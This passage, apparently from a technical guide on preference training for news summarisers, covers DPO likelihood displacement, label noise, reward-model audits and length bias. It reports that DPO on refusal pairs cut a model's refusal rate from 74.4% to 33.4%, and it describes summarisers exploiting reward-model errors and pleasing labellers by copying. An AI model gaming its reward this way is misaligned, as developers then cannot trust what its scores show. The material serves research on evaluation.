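In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where DPO makes the chosen summary less likely. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to other good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training the small model OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and much of that probability went to "Yes". Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs.

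The cause is how a model represents words. Each word has a vector, and the model scores a possible next word by multiplying its vector by one that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third word's score more than the chosen word's.

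For example, suppose the vector for "eight" is (3, 1), for "three" (3, 0) and for "several" (0, 2). If "eight" is the chosen word and "three" the rejected one, the chosen vector minus the rejected one is (0, 1). A step of (0, 1) adds 1 to the score for "eight", 0 to the score for "three" and 2 to the score for "several".

| Next word | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | 70% | 67% |
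| Three | 20% | 7% |
| Several | 10% | 26% |

The step lowered the loss, because "eight" is now more than nine times as likely as "three". But the summariser is also slightly less likely to write the right number and much more likely to write "several months". That phrase is vague but true, so the displacement is fairly benign. If the third word were "eighteen", the displacement would make a new factual error more likely. The example leaves out changes to the word vectors, which training also adjusts.

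For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

H_c is the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position in the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is close to 0 if the two sums are nearly equal, as they should be for the eight-month and three-month summaries, and strongly negative if they point in unrelated directions. A padded summary whose sum points in the same direction as H_c but has twice the length would get a positive score, higher than that of an exact copy.

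The CHES score identified the training pairs that contributed most to displacement. Measures based on shared words did not, so surface similarity is only a rough warning sign. In a safety test, DPO on pairs meant to teach Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT loss.

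Near-identical summaries can be useful training pairs. Ye and colleagues got their largest gains from beam-search candidates that were 94% similar. This is compatible with the earlier result if most of the probability lost by the chosen summary went to other faithful summaries, because they measured the faithfulness of what the model wrote, not the probability of the chosen summary. Their data also covered many articles, so the effects of other pairs could cancel one pair's harmful effect, which can't happen with a single prompt.

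Large differences in wording have risks too. Lakara and colleagues thought that heavy paraphrasing taught their model style instead of faithfulness, although the differences in their results were within random variation. For near-identical news pairs, a reasonable precaution is to track the average probability the model assigns to the chosen summaries during training. If it falls, the developer can read a few newly generated summaries to see what the model writes instead.

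### Whether the chosen summary matters more than the contrast

Perhaps developers should worry less about the quality gap between the two summaries and more about the quality of the chosen one. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, the results changed very little. Better chosen responses consistently helped, even when the gap stayed the same. They think a larger gap helps mainly because the chosen response tends to be better.

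Xiao and colleagues' results fit this quite well. Their 21 pairings include three with a gap of two standard deviations. For Llama instruct, the win rate rose from 38.8% when the chosen response was at the mean to 43.7% at one standard deviation above and 47.8% at two. It also rose at each step for both base models, though not for Mistral instruct. The quality of the rejected response mattered mostly at the extremes.

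The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the model DPO produces helps to explain this. It reweights the starting model's probabilities by the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, the starting model's probabilities cancel and leave only the distribution of chosen responses, so the trained model can't be better than its chosen examples. The loss also doesn't directly raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the pairs.

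*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a result that seems to contradict this. In its experiments, Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned from pairs in which even the chosen responses came from weaker models. When the chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Tülu scored 0.4 points higher on average than with its original preference data, in which the chosen responses were much better. When they came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Tülu's accuracy on a set of school math problems rose by 5.5 points, although the Llama model is worse at those problems than Tülu was before this training.

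The same formula can account for this too. Suppose a strong summariser writes "eight" 70% of the time, and two weaker models supply the chosen and rejected summaries. With β at 1, DPO would give these results:

| Duration in the summary | Strong model before | Chosen summaries | Rejected summaries | Strong model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 70% | 50% | 30% | 84% |
| Three months | 20% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
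| Several months | 10% | 20% | 20% | 7% |

The chosen summaries are right only half the time, so SFT on them would make the strong model worse. DPO improves the model because "eight" is more common among the chosen summaries than among the rejected ones. The effect would be stronger at a smaller β. So the limit that applies when rejected responses come from the starting model doesn't hold for every kind of pair.

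But the strong model can learn from weak pairs only what differs between their two sources. If both weaker models wrote "three months" equally often, it would learn nothing about the duration. If the better of the two also invented causes more often, perhaps because it wrote more fluently, DPO would train the strong model to invent them too. For news, a faithful chosen summary is still safer.

### Which disagreements remain

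Some of the conflicts disappear once it is clear what each experiment varied and how reliable its labels were.

| Experiment | Task | What varied | How reliable the labels were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Chat | Quality gap, probably along with wording and likelihood | Scores from a reward model, least reliable for small gaps |
| Chen and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Whether training included near-ties | Human labels, with ties picked by a DPO model |
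| Cai and colleagues, different sources | Code and mathematics | Who wrote the rejected response, and so its likelihood and wording | Automatic checks confirmed that every rejected response was wrong |
| Cai and colleagues, same source | Code | Likelihood, with quality and length nearly constant | Tests confirmed that every rejected response was wrong |
| Razin and colleagues, one-word answers | Agreeing or disagreeing with a statement | Which words were chosen and rejected | Fixed by the researchers |
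| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | General tasks | Quality of the chosen and rejected responses together | Based on which model wrote the response |

The quality of the rejected response had little effect in Pan and colleagues' experiments, while its source clearly mattered in Cai and colleagues'. These results are compatible because the rejected programs were all wrong and differed mainly in likelihood and wording. The recommendation to avoid the very worst sample and the poor results for gibberish both suggest that a rejected summary should at least be a recognisable attempt at the task.

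Researchers still disagree about how useful a model's own mistakes are as rejected responses. Cao and Wang got some of their best results on XSum from the summariser's own output, and in work on image descriptions, pairs made from the model's own output directly reduced its most common errors. Cai and colleagues found that such pairs worked worst for code. The findings may differ because of the task, the similarity between the two responses, or what the researchers measured, since a model can make its most common error less often without improving overall.

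An experiment on news could separate these explanations by using the same chosen summary and the same kind of factual error in every comparison. Two sets of rejected summaries would copy the chosen wording except for the error, which would be one the summariser often makes in the first set, such as "three months", and an unlikely one in the second, such as "seven months". Two more sets would contain the same errors in summaries worded differently from the chosen one. An annotator would confirm that each rejected summary has exactly one error and that the errors are about equally serious. The quality gap would then be nearly constant, so any difference between the trained summarisers would have to come from wording or likelihood.

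## Checking the labels and the reward model trained on them

Every way of building pairs leaves some labels that are wrong and some that are right for a reason the developer didn't intend, such as length. Both problems take less work to find before training than after.

### Re-labelling a sample

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of news summaries. An auditor takes 200 at random, reads each article closely and picks the better summary without seeing the label. The auditor's choice matches the label on 160 pairs, or 80%.

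That doesn't mean 20% of the labels are wrong, because the auditor makes mistakes too. Let A be the rate of agreement and a the auditor's own accuracy. If the mistakes are independent, the share of right labels is

$$p = \frac{A + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

The estimated label noise is 17% if the auditor is right 95% of the time, but 5% if the auditor is right only 83% of the time, the earlier estimate for an OpenAI labeller. The developer therefore needs to know how accurate the auditor is, and can estimate this by having a second auditor label the same pairs. With 200 pairs, either noise figure could easily be off by 6 points or more.

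The 40 disagreements are worth reading closely. Some come from wrong labels, which the developer can correct. Others come from pairs like the one with "while" and "as", where neither summary is better, and the developer can remove those.

An AI model could re-label all 1,000 pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did this for public datasets on general tasks, using an independent reward model. In most task categories, the rejected response got the higher score in a noticeable share of pairs. These disagreements are a good guide to which pairs a person should read, but they don't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong. The model's scores may be unreliable for summaries, because *Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that automatic and AI-based metrics agreed poorly with the choices of 16 annotators.

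Asking a second AI model to check a label adds limited information. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had several language models decide whether a news article supported its summary, for 7,793 summaries in several languages. They matched the human answer 70% to 74% of the time. An older model trained specifically for this task correlated better with the human answers (0.59, against 0.50 for the best of the others). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer as each other 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree only about 60% of the time, so they mostly disagreed with the human labels on the same summaries.

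### Predicting the labels without the article

A label about faithfulness should depend on the article. A developer can check this by trying to predict the labels from the summaries alone, using three predictors. The first always picks the longer summary, the second always picks the one that copies more, and the third is a small classifier trained on the pairs without the article. Cross-validation ensures that the classifier is scored on pairs it wasn't trained on. The developer splits the pairs into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats until every part has been the test set.

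In OpenAI's data, the length rule predicts labels better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from the same model so that differences between models couldn't affect the result. Labellers chose the longer summary 54% to 57% of the time on Reddit posts and 62% of the time on CNN/DailyMail. The copying rule matched 53% to 58% of the labels on Reddit posts but only 50% on CNN/DailyMail.

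Suppose the summariser in training wrote both summaries in 500 of the developer's 1,000 pairs. In the other 500, a stronger model wrote the chosen summary and the summariser wrote the rejected one. The results below are invented.

| Predictor | Same writer | Different writers | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summary | 54% | 74% | 64% |
| More copying | 51% | 47% | 49% |
| Classifier without the article | 56% | 96% | 76% |

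Nothing stands out in the same-writer half. With 500 pairs, any result from about 46% to 54% is compatible with chance, and 56% is barely outside that range.

A high score is sometimes appropriate. The scrambled version of the bridge summary is plainly worse even to someone who hasn't read the article, so a classifier should reject it. But nobody can tell from the summaries alone whether the bridge will close for eight months or three, so the classifier should score close to 50% on pairs meant to teach faithfulness.

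The classifier reached 96% in the other half because it only had to recognise the style of the stronger model, which wrote every chosen summary. A reward model can learn to do the same. It would then also score about 96% on held-out pairs built the same way, even if it ignored the article. The developer can test for this with pairs in which the summariser wrote the better summary and the stronger model wrote the worse one. If the reward model still prefers the stronger model's summaries, it has learned to recognise the writer.

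Pairs made from small corrections to the summariser's own summaries don't have this shortcut, because both sides have the same style. Dropping pairs can fix the length imbalance, but the chosen summary is longer in 370 of the 500 different-writer pairs, so balancing them would mean dropping 240.

All of this requires a record of who wrote each summary. OpenAI's full release contains about 177,000 comparisons of summaries from 81 sources. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used such records to sort these comparisons into categories, including two samples from one model, two sizes of one model family, and a person's summary against a model's. A developer can report the scores in the table separately for each category.

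### How much label noise DPO tolerates

Some wrong labels will survive any audit. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much they harm a summariser. The researchers used a T5 model with 770 million parameters to write eight summaries of each TL;DR post, then randomly grouped them into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with a much larger "gold" reward model trained on OpenAI's comparisons. They treated its labels as correct, so they could introduce a known share of errors by flipping some of them. After DPO, they used the gold model to compare the summariser's output with the starting model's.

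Adding 10 points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained summariser still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random. A larger β and more dropout, two common ways to reduce overfitting, mostly did not help.

The DPO loss helps to explain why training survives so much noise. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the margin at which the loss is lowest. For a pair in which one summary is clearly better and a share ε of labels is wrong, it is

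$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The target margin is 2.2 at 10% label noise, 0.4 at 40%, and 0 at 50%. Random mistakes weaken the preference but don't reverse it unless more than half of the labels are wrong.

Weak preferences take more data to distinguish from chance. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that a simplified model can learn nearly perfectly if noise stays below 50% by a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. By the paper's formula, ignoring a slowly changing factor, 20% noise requires about 3 times as many pairs as clean labels do, 40% requires 25 times, and 45% requires 100 times. This fits the TL;DR experiment, where the damage accelerated as noise increased. The theory also predicts that noise does more harm when good and bad responses are hard to tell apart.

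Label noise can be low overall but still do serious damage if it is concentrated in one kind of pair. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 news pairs contain a confidently worded invented figure, and annotators overlook it and choose the wrong summary in 70 of them. Those mistakes add only 7 percentage points to the overall noise, but 70% of the labels in this group are wrong and the target margin is −0.85, so training teaches the summariser to invent figures. An audit should therefore estimate noise separately for each kind of error.

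Real mistakes seem to cluster. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise is widespread in public preference datasets, whoever labelled them, and that complex or ambiguous prompts typically cause more disagreement. Gao and colleagues put the usual noise rate at 20% to 40%, but they count every disagreement with a reference label as an error. Their highest figure for reward models on TL;DR is 27%. If the human labels are right only 83% of the time, the audit formula converts that 27% to a true error rate of about 15%.

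Later experiments partly support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for general tasks and replaced half of the labels with arbitrary ones, which should make about a quarter of all the labels wrong. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.

Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on TL;DR with 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference labels flipped. Their method trains a small network to weight each pair, and rewards the network when the summariser's preferences stay the same after the post is machine-translated into Chinese and back. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the resulting summariser beat plain DPO on 61% to 62% of posts at every noise rate and lost on at most 14%. The experiment didn't include a model trained on unflipped labels, so it can't confirm how fast quality falls as noise increases.

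The researchers also tried multiplying each pair's loss by σ(m), which is large when the model agrees with the label. This worked about as well at 30% noise but less well at 20% and 40%. At a margin of −2, where the model disagrees with the label, multiplying by σ(m) cuts DPO's gradient weight from 0.88 to about 0.1. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right and the model keeps writing "three months", it reduces the weight of the pair that would correct the model.

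### When to drop doubtful labels

The two main experiments on summaries reached opposite conclusions about whether to reduce noise by removing the least certain labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers' low-confidence judgements were less useful than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding labellers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help either. Gao and colleagues found that dropping low-confidence pairs consistently improved the summariser for two of their three types of noise, even when it removed over half of the data.

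Their three types of noise differ in which pairs get wrong labels. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. The second type imitates hesitant people, who make more mistakes when two summaries are close in quality. The third imitates a faulty reward model by adding random errors to each summary's score. The table shows the chance of a wrong label at different gaps between the gold scores, calculated from the settings that produce 20% noise overall.

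| Gap in gold score | Random flips | Hesitant people | Faulty reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 41% |
| 1.4 | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| 3.0 | 20% | 3% | 9% |

The filter that worked well kept only pairs with a gap of at least 1.4. It removes many mistakes of the second and third types, but it can't reduce the noise rate when the flips are random, and it didn't help against them in the experiment. A much stricter filter did harm in every case because too little data remained.

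If a weak labeller makes careless mistakes on all kinds of pairs, their errors are close to randomly flipped labels. Dropping such labellers mainly shrinks the dataset, especially after OpenAI had dismissed the worst ones.

Mistakes in the low-confidence labels do cluster on close pairs, so these labels need a different explanation. The main concern is how often they are right. Huang and colleagues trained reward models on OpenAI's comparisons and reported how often the models agreed with the labels at each point of the labellers' 9-point scale. The 6.9-billion-parameter model agreed with 80% and 77% of the labels at the two ends of the scale, and with 59% and 58% of those next to the middle. Labellers used both ends to express certainty, one for each summary, but Huang and colleagues took the lowest point to mean very low confidence and were surprised by the high agreement there.

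If the model and the labellers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, these figures mean that confident labels are right about 87% of the time and hesitant ones about 71%. To weigh quality against quantity, take the number of right labels minus the number of wrong ones and divide by the square root of the total, since random variation grows with the square root. For 500 confident and 500 hesitant labels, this gives:

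| Hesitant labels that are right | All 1,000 labels | Only the 500 confident ones |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 18.3 | 16.5 |
| 60% | 14.9 | 16.5 |

The hesitant labels are worth keeping if more than about 65% of them are right. OpenAI's hesitant labels probably were that accurate, so including them helped. The estimate of their accuracy is rough, because a reward model trained on people's labels will repeat some of their mistakes, which makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

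The filter in the TL;DR experiment also had an advantage that no developer has, because its confidence estimates came from the gold model that defined the right answers and later scored the summariser. In practice, developers must get these estimates from the labeller or from a model that may be wrong about the same pairs.

For news summaries, it makes sense to keep labels that human annotators were unsure about, unless an audit shows that fewer than about 65% of them are correct. It also makes sense to be stricter with machine labels, as Pace and colleagues were.

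### Training on pairs that people agree or disagree about

The calculation above treats each label as a vote on the same question, which leaves out that a close pair can teach a distinction a clear one can't. Gooding and Mansoor tested this with OpenAI pairs that more than one person had judged. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement among annotators, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement similar to the original data, and one chosen at random. They trained a T5-XXL reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 random pairs.

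The reward model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate and improved fastest. The one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst, as expected, since an 11-to-11 vote doesn't show which summary is better.

Gooding and Mansoor then compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries, although the models had been trained only on Reddit posts. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of comparisons that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.75 means the two rankings agree on about seven comparisons out of eight.

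| Scorer | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Reward model, high agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Reward model, mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Reward model, random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The most accurate model overall was therefore one of the weakest on factual consistency, where it did worse than simple word overlap. The high-agreement set gave the best results on this measure. Perhaps people agree most easily when one summary has an obvious error, so a model trained on those pairs learns to detect errors, while the choice between closer summaries depends on what they include. A developer who wants a faithful news summariser shouldn't choose a reward model by overall accuracy alone.

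In the last step, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small T5 summariser by reinforcement learning. The mixed set again gave the best result and the low-agreement set the worst. With the high-agreement set, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L didn't rise, which they take as a sign that very clear pairs can teach superficial features. But this step is weak evidence because they measured quality with ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with labellers on only about 57% of pairs from supervised models and 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback.

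The training sets were also small. Only some pairs had repeated judgements, so the random set resembled the mixed one, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to sampling chance. Agreement also affects both the quality gap and the accuracy of the label, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that pairs with an obvious difference are easy to generate and label automatically, so annotators can spend their time on the difficult ones. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

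### Testing the reward model on known differences

A reward model's agreement with held-out labels can't be better than the labels allow. Stiennon and colleagues therefore also built pairs in which they knew which summary should win. These are the results for their 6.7-billion-parameter model:

| Better summary | Worse summary | Better one preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Improved by a human editor | Same summary before the edit | 82.8% |
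| Original | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences in shuffled order | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | Same title twice | 58.4% |
| Reference | Reference followed by "What should I do?" | 74.5% |

The model detects reversed roles almost every time, so it does more than match words. On the edits, its rate is close to the 84.1% that other people achieved, but it can have a similar rate without making the same choices as people. In a more detailed breakdown of the edits, the model and the human judge agreed on 76.7% of pairs.

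Results for single edits are similarly mixed. When an editor changed "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a rejected admirer, the score rose by 0.82, meaning the model gave the edited version a 69% chance of being preferred to the original. In a summary about a woman who smashes the writer's phone, the editor corrected the loss of "a good friend" to the loss of a good phone. The score fell by 0.64, meaning the model gave the corrected version only a 35% chance.

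The last two rows of the table show a bias toward stock phrases and repetition. The question "What should I do?" is common on Reddit, but these posts came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model still gave a higher score to the summary with the unnecessary question about two thirds of the time.

### Length bias

The reward model's clearest fault is that it undervalues improvements that make a summary shorter. When an edit both improved and shortened a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

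Length also complicates the results on news. The model, which had trained only on Reddit posts, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of CNN/DailyMail pairs, almost the same as the 66.9% agreement between labellers. However, always picking the longer summary gives 62.4%, so the model did only 4.1 percentage points better than a rule based on length alone.

The reward model picked the longer CNN/DailyMail summary 64.7% of the time. If this rate and the published agreement rates come from roughly the same pairs, simple algebra gives the model's agreement with labellers separately for pairs where they chose the longer summary and pairs where they chose the shorter one. The same calculation works for a second labeller. The Reddit row is for summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model.

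| Pairs | Longer chosen, reward model agrees | Longer chosen, second labeller agrees | Shorter chosen, reward model agrees | Shorter chosen, second labeller agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 76% | 74% | 61% | 66% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 75% | 73% | 52% | 56% |

On news, when a labeller preferred the shorter summary, the reward model's accuracy in predicting that choice was close to chance. A second labeller agreed with the first hardly more often, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Much of the length bias is therefore already in the labels, and a reward model that matched the labellers perfectly would have the same bias. The edits are a better test because the right answer doesn't depend on a labeller's taste for length. On the edits, the reward model is 14 points worse than people.

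Some evidence suggests that the model learned more than length. On CNN/DailyMail pairs judged by at least three labellers, the model's choice matched their joint verdict 80% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the length rule. Each figure has a standard error of 6 to 8 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Developers can report accuracy separately for pairs whose chosen summary is longer and pairs whose chosen summary is shorter. An overall accuracy of 66% is much less worrying if it combines 70% on the first group with 60% on the second than if it combines 85% with 35%.

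### More data, larger models and newer tests

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, so eight times the labelling work raised accuracy by a little over 3 points. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters should raise it by about 4 points.

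Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with open models.

| Parameters | Accuracy on TL;DR | Accuracy on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% |

DPO gives a summariser an implicit score of the same kind, the log-ratio multiplied by β, so the same tests work without a separate reward model. But at all three sizes, these implicit scores predicted the labels less accurately than a reward model trained on the same data. The reward models became more accurate as the gap between two scores grew, but their accuracy did not match the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, when the gap is 2, the higher-scoring summary should be the chosen one 88% of the time. A developer who filters pairs by score gap should check whether this holds.

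Recent accuracy figures are hard to compare without knowing which pairs the models were tested on. *SCAR* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 92,000 TL;DR comparisons and reports about 74% accuracy, 11 percentage points higher than Huang and colleagues got with a model of the same size and almost the same number of comparisons. The choice of test pairs could explain much of the gap. OpenAI's validation set has 241 combinations of sources, compared with 47 in the training set, and the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' smallest model ranged from 51% to 77% depending on the batch.

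For news, a developer can build a more direct test from a few hundred checked articles. Each pair would contain a faithful summary and a copy of about the same length with one error of a kind the summariser makes. The reward model should prefer the faithful summary. The developer then edits the article to make the error true, for example by changing the bridge closure from eight months to three, and scores the same two summaries again. If the reward model still prefers the summary that says "eight months", it isn't using the article.

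## Testing a news summariser fine-tuned on the pairs

An early news summariser trained on human preferences did very well with its labellers, mostly by copying text from the articles. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers saw four summaries of a CNN/DailyMail article and picked the best, which gives three preference pairs with the same chosen summary. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 such choices and used it to train the summariser by reinforcement learning. Labelling continued throughout, and they retrained the reward model 19 times.

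They then compared the result with other summaries of 1,024 articles, by majority vote of three labellers.

| Compared with | Trained summariser wins |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 91% |
| GPT-2 after SFT on the highlights | 80% |
| The human-written highlights | 84% |
| The article's first three sentences | 40% |

The summariser copied whole sentences 98% of the time, which made it accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model, 29 of the summariser's were fully supported by the article, compared with 19 of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model's. A version that went through SFT before reinforcement learning copied whole sentences 30% of the time, and 20 of its 30 summaries were accurate. Labellers preferred the first summariser's summaries to this version's in 74% of comparisons.

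The instructions partly explain this, since they told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced the copying. That doesn't explain why labellers liked copied text so much better than the highlights, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Labels arrived during training, so the researchers didn't catch this in time. Some of the preference was probably deserved, though, since the highlights often leave out key points or add facts that the article lacks.

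The same pool of labellers supplied the training data and judged the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a high win rate under these conditions shows only that the model has learned what the labellers reward, which may not be what the researchers wanted.

### Reddit preferences applied to news

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely and collected comparisons in batches. They trained their models only on Reddit posts, then had labellers rate the models' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale from 1 to 7. All the models in the table except T5 have 6.7 billion parameters.

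| Source of the summaries | Average length in characters | Overall quality | Gain per 100 extra characters | Estimated quality at 175 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 | 4.59 |
| Human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 | 4.94 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 | 5.50 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 | 5.35 |

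The model trained on Reddit preferences almost matched the one trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. Longer summaries cover more and tend to get higher ratings, so the raw scores understate how well it did. The researchers used a linear regression to estimate how much each model's rating rises with length. The last column uses those slopes to estimate each model's rating at 175 characters. At that length, the preference-trained model is ahead of the news model and 0.66 points ahead of its Reddit SFT counterpart. The unadjusted gap with the SFT model was 0.84, so length explains only about a fifth of it.

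The adjustment is less reliable in the other direction. At 300 characters, the same calculation would give the preference-trained model 6.34, better than the article's first three sentences. But its summaries rarely came close to that length, with a standard deviation of 30 characters, and the trend may not stay linear that far out.

For Reddit posts, labellers compared summaries directly, so the researchers used a logistic regression to predict which summary labellers preferred, based on which model wrote each one and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. This adjustment lowered the model's win rate over the reference summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%.

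Copying doesn't explain the result either. On news, 51% of the preference-trained model's word pairs also occurred in the article, compared with 57% for its SFT counterpart. But in the smaller 1.3-billion-parameter models, preference training raised the share from 60% to 65%, close to the 66% for a model of that size trained on news, so copying could easily have been a problem here too.

### Training too hard against the reward model

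Training a summariser against a reward model pushes it towards text that scores highly, and some text scores highly only because of errors in the reward model. The smaller OpenAI reward model, for example, usually gave a higher score to a summary with an unnecessary "What should I do?" at the end. A little training mostly improves the summaries, but with more training the summariser exploits more of these errors. Over-optimisation is the point at which quality falls while the score keeps rising.

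Stiennon and colleagues got overtrained text when they weakened the penalty on drift from the SFT model. Their final summarisers had drifts of 14 and 18, measured as an average log-ratio, while the model that produced the published examples of overtrained text had a drift of 250.

A simpler way to use a reward model is to sample N summaries and keep the one with the highest score. The drift is then

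$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is only 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.2 for 512. At the same average reward, people rated these summaries about as highly as those from reinforcement learning, although the latter had drifted further. Drift is therefore a poor measure of damage by itself. Choosing samples by ROUGE also went wrong, and its best result came sooner and was much worse than the reward models' best.

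DPO has no separate reward model for the summariser to exploit, but the preference pairs can have the same biases as a reward model. It makes sense to save the summariser at several points during training and have people compare the versions, because the one with the lowest loss may not write the best summaries.

### More faithful summaries that a judge liked less

A summariser can also improve on the criterion used to label its training pairs but get worse on others. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare summaries from before and after training on faithfulness pairs, using 500 source texts per dataset. They asked it to consider informativeness, coherence and legibility as well as factuality.

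| Model | Wins after training, XSum | Wins after training, TL;DR | ROUGE-L on XSum, before | ROUGE-L on XSum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 51.4% | 47.2% | 36.4 | 33.9 |
| GPT-J | 44.2% | 46.8% | 25.0 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 42.0% | 43.4% | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 39.0% | 40.8% | 14.8 | 14.0 |

With 500 comparisons, the 51.4% is a tie, but the other three XSum results are clear losses. Models that gained less in AlignScore also did worse in the comparisons. BART gained almost 25 points and tied, while DeepSeek gained less than one point and lost most often.

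The researchers asked the judge to explain its choices and found that it favoured detailed summaries, but their trained models had learned to leave out details that might be wrong. For the bridge story, such a model might write, "The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge while engineers replace corroded supports." Nothing in that sentence is false, but a reader would want to know when the closure starts and how long it lasts. The researchers accept the lower ROUGE-L scores because the reference summaries contain errors, so matching them less closely isn't necessarily a loss.

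The judge's verdict isn't decisive, because the judge may have missed errors in the detailed summaries, as people often do, and a language model's stated reasons don't always show what determined its choice. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training on faithfulness pairs from FeedSum barely reduced completeness. But pairs labelled only for faithfulness don't reward a model for keeping useful details, so a developer could also require the chosen summary to cover at least as much as the rejected one.

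### Scoring groups instead of fixed pairs

Many recent summarisers learn from groups of fresh summaries instead of a fixed set of pairs. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several summaries of an article, a scorer gives each a reward r, and each summary gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes summaries with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose three versions of the bridge summary score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and one with "three months" scores 0.3. The advantages are 0.85, 0.43, 0.43 and −1.71, so the factual error has the largest effect. Unlike a preference pair, the group preserves how much better one summary is than another. If all four scored the same, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. However, the scorer has to work automatically during training,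 so nobody can check its labels before the model learns from them.

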